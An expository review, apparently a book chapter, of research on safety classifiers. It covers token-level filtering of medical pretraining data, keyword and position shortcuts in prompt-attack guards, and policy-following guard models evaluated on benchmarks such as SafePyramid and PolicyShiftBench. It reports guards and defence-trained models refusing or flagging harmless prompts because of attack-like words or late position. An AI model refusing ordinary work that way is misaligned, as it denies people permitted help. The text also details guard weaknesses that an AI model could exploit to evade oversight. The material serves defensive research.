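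For example, if every attack in the training set contains the word "ignore" and no harmless prompt does, a classifier that only checks for the word makes no mistakes on that set. Boundary examples, here harmless prompts that contain "ignore", can rule this out, as they can in refusal training.

### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford built a classifier for an experiment that removed medicine from a model's training data while keeping related subjects, especially biology. They based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in three medical tests they later used to evaluate the models. The definition included treatments, medical devices, virology and neurology, and excluded psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery. Matching the definition to the tests makes the results easier to interpret, but the tests can't show whether the definition wrongly leaves out a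 topic.

They wanted a label for every token, and few datasets have these. They got them from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite another model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands:

h ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on any given token. Because so few are active at once, many features respond to one recognisable kind of text, and a language model can describe them in words. The labelling had four steps:

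1. The researchers took a public sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
3. They labelled a token medical if its activation was at least four standard deviations above the mean on at least two of these features.
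4. They also labelled a token medical if it was next to a medical token and had any positive activation on at least one medical feature. They repeated this step until no labels changed.

One strong activation was not enough because some features are very broad: a token from biochemistry, for example, might activate a feature for health information in general. The rule for neighbouring tokens extends the label from single words to phrases, so it covers all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". The researchers chose the exact numbers mostly by looking at the results.

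Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so it was used to label only a sample of 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic texts. A much smaller classifier was then trained on 8.2 million tokens from that sample, half of them medical. Its final layer takes the activations of two small language models, one processing the text from left to right and the other from right to left, so the score for "virus" can depend on the words on both sides.

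They compared versions by their *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Language model under the final layer | F1 on web text |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| One 65-million-parameter model trained on educational web pages | 0.834 |
| Two 61-million-parameter models, one for each direction | 0.880 |
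| The same, with biomedical papers as half of the training text | 0.877 |
| Two 113-million-parameter models | 0.885 |
| Two 224-million-parameter models | 0.894 |

Small models trained for the task did better than a larger general one. However, the scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain systematic mistakes, and a classifier that copied those mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. So the researchers did not aim for perfect agreement. To check that the scores were still useful, they filtered training data with each classifier, removing 20% of tokens each time, and found that classifiers with higher scores made better filters.

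### Why did the classifier with the higher score make the worse filter?

The researchers also trained a classifier for whole documents, using the same pair of language models and labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Its F1 score on web text was 0.941, higher than the token classifier's 0.894, but it removed medical ability much less effectively.

The two scores measure different things. The document classifier gets full credit for flagging a medical document, even if much of the text in it is harmless. It flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in them were medical. Most of the documents it didn't flag also contained medical tokens, since only about 23% of all documents had none.

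Suppose a document classifier makes no mistakes on 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. It removes 18 documents, which contain 9,000 medical and 9,000 harmless tokens. If we assume that 5% of the tokens in the other 82 documents are medical, 4,100 medical tokens stay in the training data. The classifier has a perfect F1 score of 1 when counted by document, but counted by token, its precision is 50%, its recall is 69% and its F1 is 0.58.

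A token filter can remove the medical parts of a document and leave the rest. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In *loss masking*, the model still receives medical tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never receives it.

They measured the effect by comparing training compute:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

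For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. After token removal, the model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute.

The researchers separately measured how hard it was to restore the ability in a finished model by training the models further on medical papers. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. Token removal was therefore about nine times as hard to undo as document filtering, a large advantage but much smaller than the gap between 30 and 7,000.

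The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects. When the researchers asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the models trained with document filtering, loss masking and removal all described a cold in terms of low temperatures.

A filter can look more effective because it removes more text. The researchers therefore varied the thresholds of both classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less.

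Glarou and Jaggi also compared document filtering with token filtering, with less clear results. In their largest models, each filter removed 20% of tokens. They measured the models' loss on the correct answers to test questions, which rises as those answers become harder to predict. Document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Token filtering therefore suppressed medicine more strongly but not more selectively, since both increases were a little over twice as large. Undoing token filtering also took about twice as much further training. Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the filters to do equal damage to biology, so their results don't contradict the earlier comparison, but they do show that token filtering can substantially harm performance in neighbouring subjects.

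### Wrong labels and low thresholds

The best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random before filtering. Flipping 5% of them, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less once it was high.

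In practice, a classifier's errors are rarely random. It might miss almost all of one branch of medicine, and a model could then learn that branch well while still scoring poorly on medical text on average.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a similar sensitivity in a simpler setting, where they knew every correct label. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories went unlabelled.

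One remedy is to lower the threshold. A filter with a low threshold removes nearly all of the target and most of the harmless text near it, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing more tokens brought models closer to the intended combination of poor performance in medicine and good performance elsewhere. However, it also made models of a given size worse at everything. A low threshold therefore works best for developers with computing power to spare. The second stage of the *Deep Ignorance* filter also used a very low threshold.

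Better labels may not be available for every target, since a sparse autoencoder may lack suitable features for it. But token classifiers did not need such precise labels. When the researchers gave every token the label of its document or sentence, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. This is probably because the labeling errors partly cancel out. "And" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, while "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones.

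Token classifiers could also become more accurate than the weak classifiers that labeled their training data. The researchers trained the weak classifiers on a 13-million-parameter model, then used their labels to train a classifier on the larger 224-million-parameter pair. Document classifiers trained this way were less accurate than the weak ones.

Shilov and colleagues propose a training method that tolerates missing labels. They reserve a small part of the network for the target, here one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units. Text labelled as Spanish can change only this part, which the researchers set to zero after training. Unlabelled Spanish stories can change the whole network, but they mostly change the reserved part, so deleting it also removes much of what the model learned from them. The resulting model was somewhat worse at English than one trained on filtered data.

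They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared their method with a narrow filter, which removed only articles classified as biology, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At the same level of general knowledge, their method left less biology than either filter, but needed about 6% more compute. It was no harder to undo than the broad filter, since both models needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, compared with 85 million for the narrow filter and 13 million for RMU.

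### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model without medical knowledge may still answer medical questions badly, so developers may want it to refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions and answer general questions from the Alpaca dataset, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

After document filtering, the model's refusals spread to general questions, which it refused almost as often as medical ones. After token removal, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of general ones. With loss masking, it refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, again with no notable rise in refusals of general ones.

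The researchers suggest that refusal is easy to learn here because the model only has to distinguish between the kind of text it learned and the kind it didn't. Document filtering may blur this distinction, since it leaves a lot of medical text in the training data. The form of the refusal also matters. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a sentence, refusals spread much less after document filtering.

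If this explanation is right, a filtered model should be poor at distinguishing one removed subject from another. A test on smaller models supported this, as classifiers using filtered models' activations were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease than classifiers using an unfiltered model's. Developers who filter out several subjects may therefore be unable to teach the model a different rule for each.

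### Suspicious words in harmless prompts

Guard models classify whole prompts or responses, and some also receive a written policy to apply. Their training examples often follow a few recognisable patterns. Li and colleagues took five guards designed to detect prompt attacks and tested them on about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts, and on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. They then removed those words from the 113 prompts and tested the guards again. The table shows the share of prompts each guard flagged in each test.

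| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts with suspicious words | The same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because they use the same prompts. The suspicious words raised the flag rate by 30 percentage points for ProtectAIv2 and by between 8 and 11 points for PromptGuard2, LakeraGuard and FMOPS. They changed Deepset's result on only one prompt. LakeraGuard still flagged almost half of the prompts without the words, so it must have reacted to something else in them.

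The paper's text gives the effect of a suspicious word as 40% to 50%. That figure fits only LakeraGuard and ProtectAIv2, and only when the baseline is the ordinary prompts, which also differ in other ways.

The researchers also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train the main model itself to resist attacks. Mistral refused 2.7% of the 113 prompts without a defence, 15% with StruQ and none with SecAlign. Llama 3 refused 7% without a defence, 12% with StruQ and 16% with SecAlign. Defence training can therefore make a model react to suspicious words, but it doesn't always.

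A defence can also rely too much on position. When a prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 4% of the second without StruQ. Attacks often come late in the training prompts, so a late position predicts the label. Some of this effect may be intended, since StruQ trains a model to give less weight to instructions outside a designated part of the prompt, but refusing a harmless exam question serves no purpose.

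### Guards that react to fragments

Many guard models output a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", and use the probability of that word as the score. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages shortcuts, because the model is trained to predict only that word, and a short fragment of the prompt may be enough to predict it.

They tested this by revealing each XSTest prompt to the guards a tenth at a time. The scores often jumped from low to almost certainly unsafe as soon as an alarming fragment appeared, such as "credit card details" in a request about a fictional character. A jump isn't necessarily a mistake, since part of a prompt can look worse than the whole. Errors on complete prompts are better evidence, so the researchers also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

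| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | Average F1 on six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 0.357 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 0.781 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 0.849 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 0.828 |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 0.848 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 0.701 |

A guard can raise few false alarms and still perform poorly overall. ShieldGemma 27B flagged almost none of the harmless prompts, but its low average F1 shows that it did poorly on tests that also contain harmful material. Llama Guard 3 flagged few harmless prompts and still did fairly well on the other tests, which makes it a more useful counterexample to the idea that guards respond only to alarming words.

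LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model. Instead of predicting a label from the text, it measures which label explains the text better:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard estimates each probability by hiding some of the words and predicting them, assuming first that the text is unsafe and then that it is safe. A positive score means that "unsafe" fits better. Every word can affect the result, so any one fragment has less influence. LLaDA-Guard flagged about half as many PHTest prompts as WildGuard, with nearly the same average F1, but it did worse on XSTest, where its F1 was 0.888 against WildGuard's 0.946.

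### Which words go with which label?

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for the source of such errors in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. For each word w and label y, they calculated

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) ÷ p(y))

where LMI stands for local mutual information. It is high for words that are both common and much more frequent under one label. The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Words such as "Write", "Create" and "Generate" went with harmful prompts. None of these words is harmful or harmless in itself. The safe examples were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands.

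To test whether guards rely on such words, the researchers made meaningless prompts by randomly combining words from the 100 most associated with harm. WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, generally flagged these prompts more often than prompts made from random vocabulary, and more often as the number of words increased.

This may help explain why results vary so much between tests. In XSTest's safe prompts, 29% of words are associated with safety and 13% with harm, close to the shares in WildGuard's safe training examples. On that test, 98% of the prompts WildGuard flagged were harmful. In OR-Bench's safe prompts, 15% of words are associated with safety and 30% with harm, and only 40% of the prompts WildGuard flagged on that test were harmful. The tests also contain different shares of harmful prompts, which affects precision regardless of wording.

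Good results on XSTest are therefore weaker evidence when a guard was trained on WildGuardMix. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes one such guard, which wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. This shows that alarming words need not cause many false positives, but prompts less like the training data would be a harder test.

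WildGuard also does more than count words. It caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, although they contain even more of the words associated with safety than the safe prompts do.

Removing the influence of keywords makes a classifier miss more harmful prompts, because the words are often a useful clue. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words in each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. At full strength, correcting for words associated with harm raised WildGuard's average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. F1 improved only slightly, from 79.6% to at most 80.8%.

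Probes can have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes that had perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts failed once telltale words were removed.

### Gaps and disagreements in the training data

Guards that check responses learn from labelled replies, and the labels can be unbalanced here as well. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, audited two datasets. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix were labelled "harmless", and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train were labelled "harmful". The individual labels may well be correct, but the imbalance taught some guards to use refusal as a shortcut for "harmless".

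Two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses relied on it much less. That data included 5,200 synthetic responses that offered other help, explained possible harms or moved the conversation to a safer subject. The guards also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that variety reduced the reliance.

Each dataset also reflects its makers' idea of what is harmful and where prompts come from. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained the same 304-million-parameter classifier on three datasets in turn and tested each version on all three. These are the F1 scores:

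| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.874 | 0.767 | 0.612 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.815 | 0.871 | 0.593 |
| ToxicChat | 0.758 | 0.663 | 0.745 |

On every test, the version trained on matching data beat the other two by between 6 and 21 percentage points. A guard's score on held-out examples from its training dataset is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on other prompts. Teaching the classifier to mark the words that justify each label helped in some cases. It raised the ToxicChat score to 0.700 for the version trained on AEGIS, but only to 0.617 for the version trained on WildGuardMix.

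The correct label is in doubt for the hardest prompts. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix on which a set of classifiers was unsure, and asked people to describe the user's intent and judge whether each prompt was harmful. The annotators' judgements of harm matched the dataset's labels for only 72% of the prompts.

Some of the mismatch reflects disagreement between people. Where several annotators judged the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they had called half of the prompts harmful, they would have agreed on about 78% of them, not much more than the 72% match with the dataset. A classifier can't learn a clear boundary from labels like these, and a test that uses them will count some defensible answers as errors.

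Ferrao and colleagues then trained classifiers on the descriptions of intent. Classifiers that learned to state the user's intent before giving a label did clearly better than those that learned only the label. The best average result on five other tests came from reinforcement learning that rewarded both a correct label and an intent that matched the human description, as judged by another language model. In a check of 100 examples from a related experiment, that model's judgments matched an expert's on 74%, while a second person's matched the expert's on 80%.

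## Can the target be a written policy that a model reads?

A trained classifier learns its target only from labels, so changing the rules behind those labels requires relabeling the data and retraining. Developers can instead give a guard model the written policy along with each item it classifies. They can then change the target by editing the policy, provided that the model's decisions depend on the policy text.

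### From fixed categories to supplied policies

Llama Guard was an early step in this direction because its prompt included a list of categories, but its training tied it to one list. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count 14 fixed categories in Llama Guard, nine in the image guard LlavaGuard and six in ShieldGemma in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. Developers can tell Llama Guard to ignore a category, but larger changes to the list require retraining.

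Organisations have many rules that no general list of harms includes. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, give the example of buying alcohol, which a shopping website may allow and a workplace purchasing system may prohibit. They found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often labelled clear rule violations by web agents as safe.

Adding a policy to the prompt of a guard with fixed categories may not help. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, a test of detecting conversations that break user-defined rules, some as ordinary as a ban on emojis. The guard caught six of the 267 violations (2.25%).

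Newer guards are therefore trained to apply whatever policy they receive. They process the policy text again for every item, whereas Anthropic uses a policy to generate the training data for its Constitutional Classifiers.

### One classification with gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released two such guards in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, both with downloadable weights. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by rewarding it when its labels under a given policy matched those of human experts.

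Suppose that a gardening forum has this invented policy:

1. Flag any post that recommends a commercial product.
2. Do not flag a recommendation that answers another member's question.
3. Rule 2 does not cover posts that link to a shop.

A member asks how to keep slugs off lettuce. Someone replies that copper tape worked for them and links to a shop that sells it. The classification would then go as follows:

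1. The forum's software sends the model the three rules, the question and the reply.
2. The model writes out its reasoning. The reply recommends a product, so rule 1 applies. It answers a question, so rule 2 would exempt it, but the shop link removes the exemption.
3. The model gives its conclusion, that the reply violates rule 1.
4. The software hides the reply or sends it to a moderator. This choice is the forum's, not the model's.

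If the forum deletes rule 3, the correct label for the same reply becomes "allowed", without new examples or training. The written reasoning can help the forum find out why a label is wrong, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't match the policy the model received.

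### Accuracy and cost

In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels for every policy.

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

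These scores look lower than the accuracy on any one policy would. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per item, but if errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each of five policies, or 93% on each of ten. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is easier to interpret. Training that model to apply policies raised its score by 14 percentage points.

OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. It recommends the policy-based approach when a harm is new or changing, there are too few examples to train a good classifier, the subject is too nuanced for a small one, or a clear explanation matters more than speed.

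Safety reasoning also uses a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small classifiers with high recall and passes only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner, much like the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Removing the violated rule

High accuracy doesn't prove that a guard follows the policy, because most policies prohibit things that a model would label harmful anyway, and the guard could often be right while ignoring the text. To test for this, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that violated the policy and deleted only the rules they broke. The conversations and the other rules stayed the same, but the correct verdict was now "safe".

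They tested Qwen3-4B, a general model, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained on user-defined policies. They also reordered the rules, which should never change a verdict. The last three columns come from GuardSet-X, a test in which a single rule decides each case.

| Model | Changed to "safe" after rule removal | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled rules | Same verdict in every order |
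|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | – | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |

DynaGuard-8B was the most accurate model when the rules were in their original order, but it lost the most accuracy when they were shuffled. It also did worst when all the violated rules were removed: it still classified the conversation as unsafe in 64% of cases.

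Part of Qwen3-4B's 64% may come from a tendency to answer "safe", because the model flagged few conversations even with the full policy, where its F1 score was only 26.9%. The results with reasoning are stronger evidence that the model follows the policy, because reasoning raised both the F1 score, to 55.1%, and the share of changed verdicts. But it also raised the average time per item from about a quarter of a second to more than eight seconds.

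When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three models labelled nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. Li and colleagues attribute the rule-removal failures partly to the models' prior ideas of harm. The result without a policy complicates this explanation, because a guard that applied only its own idea of harm would have kept flagging harmful conversations. DynaGuard-8B apparently needs some rules before it flags anything, but often doesn't need the rule that the conversation breaks. It may treat the presence of a policy as a sign that something is wrong, or apply one of the remaining rules too broadly.

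### SafePyramid: rules that depend on other rules

The gardening policy needs more than a check of each rule in turn, because rule 3 limits rule 2, which limits rule 1. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this ability with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots on subjects such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

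- At the first level, an average of 16 rules apply independently. About half concern the subject of the conversation but not anything that happens in it.
- The second level adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. The average policy has 29 rules.
- The third level expresses a similar structure in invented terminology, which the policy defines. In the gardening example, a reply with a shop link might become a "tethered leaf". The average policy has 33 rules.

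For each conversation, the model has to list every violated rule, usually about six. The table shows the share of conversations for which the whole list was correct. In the lower part of the table, the models judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole policy at once** | | | |
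| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| **One rule at a time** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

When rules depended on each other, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b almost never produced the right list from the whole policy. Judging one rule at a time raised its score from 2.0% to 42.3%, so it could apply many of the rules but couldn't work out which ones belonged together. Splitting the task is a practical remedy, but it requires one model call per rule, and someone has to record in advance which rules affect which.

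Zhang and colleagues also found that a common error with independent rules was to match words in the conversation with words in a rule and overlook who said them or whether the speaker was denying them. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had only reported as one the chatbot endorsed. This error resembles the keyword bias of trained classifiers, even though the model had the full rule. At the second level, models often applied an exception because one phrase fitted it, and missed other facts that ruled it out.

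Scores are low partly because a list must be perfect to count. If errors were independent, a model that got 54% of 16-rule lists right would be right about 96% of the time on each rule. The answer key probably contains mistakes. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and other models decided the labels by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed, and the researchers removed disputed cases. If just 1% of the remaining labels were wrong, about 28% of the third-level lists would contain an error. That would lower every model's score, but it can't explain why scores fell to 13% or why gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so much worse than GPT-5.5 on the same second-level lists. There is no human score for comparison, and models released since June 2026 may do better.

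### The same image under different policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow a given policy when judging images. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs 265 images with changing policies to make 2,000 test items. A policy for medical education might allow an anatomical photograph that a policy for a children's service would block. Of the 265 images, 262 should be blocked under some of the benchmark's policies and allowed under others.

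To label the items consistently, the researchers separated what an image contains from whether a policy permits it. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or has a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy to these facts. People who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time.

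The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of items with the same image and opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if both its answers are right:

score = pairs with both answers right ÷ all pairs

The researchers calculate this for each image and type of risk, then average the results. A guard that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses at random would score about 25%.

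| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changes its answer correctly when the policy changes. Its accuracy was only 52%, so its F1 is a poor measure of skill here. A guard that blocks everything gets an F1 of 67% if half of the items should be blocked.

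SafeEditBench, by Piao and colleagues, is a more extreme test that applies five policies to the same images. None of the images are unsafe under the most permissive policy, while 59% are unsafe under the strictest, which prohibits even kissing. A guard that relies on common sense will fail under both. Song and colleagues report that the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7% on this test, ahead of six specialised guards that scored between 27.5% and 45.6%. This fits the rule-removal result for DynaGuard-8B. Training a model as a guard can make it better at applying the policies it was trained on and worse at applying others.

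### Training on changed policies

If guards learn to ignore the policy because it rarely changes in their training data, developers could train them on examples where it does. Song and colleagues did this for PolicyShiftGuard, their own guard. After training it on varied policies in random order, they added pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. These pairs play the same role as the boundary examples in refusal training, except that the item stays the same and the rule changes. One part of the loss compares the two directly:

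loss = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here s_block is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, s_allow is its score under the permissive one, and m is the gap the developers want between the two scores. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the loss is 0.8, and training pushes the scores apart. The loss is zero once the scores differ by at least 1.

The comparison mattered more than the extra examples. This stage raised the 7-billion-parameter guard's average F1 from 72.9% to 76.9%, but when the researchers kept the extra examples and left the comparison out of the loss, F1 fell to 59.2%. The guard did less well on policies unlike those in training. Its accuracy on them was 70%, compared with 78% for Gemini 3 Flash, though its Policy Shift Score was still higher, at 70% against 56%.

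Feng and colleagues took a similar approach to text in *AdaGuard*, published in September 2026. Their guard judges records of what an AI agent did, including its tool use, and lists the policy rules the agent broke. They built the training data by changing either the policy or the record while keeping the other the same. They also reordered and renamed rules so that the guard couldn't rely on a rule's position or number. They then trained the guard with reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward for a complete and correct list and less for a partly correct one.

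| Model | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety (AdaGuard's own test) | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard-8B and DynaGuard-8B each did better on the test that came with its own training data, so some of AdaGuard's advantage on AdaptiveSafety probably comes from training on similar policies and records. GPT-5.2, a general model, beat both guards on DynaBench. Even on AdaptiveSafety, AdaGuard-8B found only 66% of the violated rules. Feng and colleagues didn't train versions that each left out one part of the method, so it's unclear whether the changed policies, the reward or something else produced the improvement.

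Li and colleagues also trained a guard, LPG, giving it a new selection of rules with each training example. LPG reached 97% accuracy on GuardSet-X, compared with 82% for DynaGuard-8B. But on a version of DynaBench with shuffled and removed rules, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%. Training on changed policies clearly helps with similar policies, but the evidence that it produces a guard that works with any policy is much weaker.

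### Problems with the policy itself

Even a guard that followed its policy perfectly would make mistakes if the policy was unclear or incomplete. Vague terms are the most familiar problem. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 tests of AI agents' safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules, while another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining the term. Only 9% had rules specific enough to check. In one test, a sales assistant was supposed to refuse to say whether a potential customer was qualified, but to answer an almost identical question in another task.

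Ordinary verbs can also be ambiguous. Feng and colleagues point out that a ban on attempting an action and a ban on completing it give different verdicts when the attempt fails. A rule that agents must not delete records doesn't specify whether a failed attempt to delete one is a violation.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the gardening forum bans all shop links but also tells moderators to keep every safety warning. A member then warns of a recalled pesticide and links to the shop's recall notice. The policies in SafePyramid specify which rule takes priority, so there is a right answer. If a policy doesn't, the guard has to choose which rule to apply, and its choice may change with the policy's wording or order.

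A third problem is that a policy's writers may not think of every case. In the rule-removal test, "safe" is the correct answer once the rule is gone. In practice, a missing rule may be a deliberate permission or an oversight, and the text is the same either way. A guard that follows only the text will let through whatever the writers forgot to prohibit. If it also uses its own judgement, it may catch some of these cases, but it will block things the writers meant to allow. Adding a general clause against "anything similarly harmful" only brings back the problem of vague terms.

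Finally, the verdict may depend on facts that the guard doesn't have. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an agent shopping for a party is allowed to buy only one cake and spend no more than $200. Each purchase can be acceptable on its own while the total breaks the rule, so a guard that checks one action at a time will miss the violation. A guard that sees only the conversation also can't check facts outside it, such as a user's claim that their employer has authorised a request or that a plane ticket is theirs.

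### Turning rules into code

For AI agents, developers can avoid some of these problems by enforcing rules with ordinary software. An agent acts through tools, such as a function that cancels a ticket, and a program can check each call before it runs. If an airline prohibits cancelling a ticket after the flight has departed, the program can look up the departure in the airline's database and reject the call. This check doesn't depend on a model's interpretation, and it uses a fact that may never appear in the conversation.

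Hong and colleagues analysed the policies of three agents: an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. The share was 82% for the airline, 94% for the car and 60% for medical records. The overall figure is a rough guide at best, because a language model had written most of the medical policy after the original test came with no policy.

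Nearly all of the 93 rules needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool call against a database, restricting the format of the agent's output, requiring the user to confirm an action, or using a fixed message. Five needed more elaborate methods, such as tracking where information came from.

The researchers then ran the agents with the policy in their prompts, once without the code and once with it. For the medical assistant, the table uses the version with a separate tool for each task.

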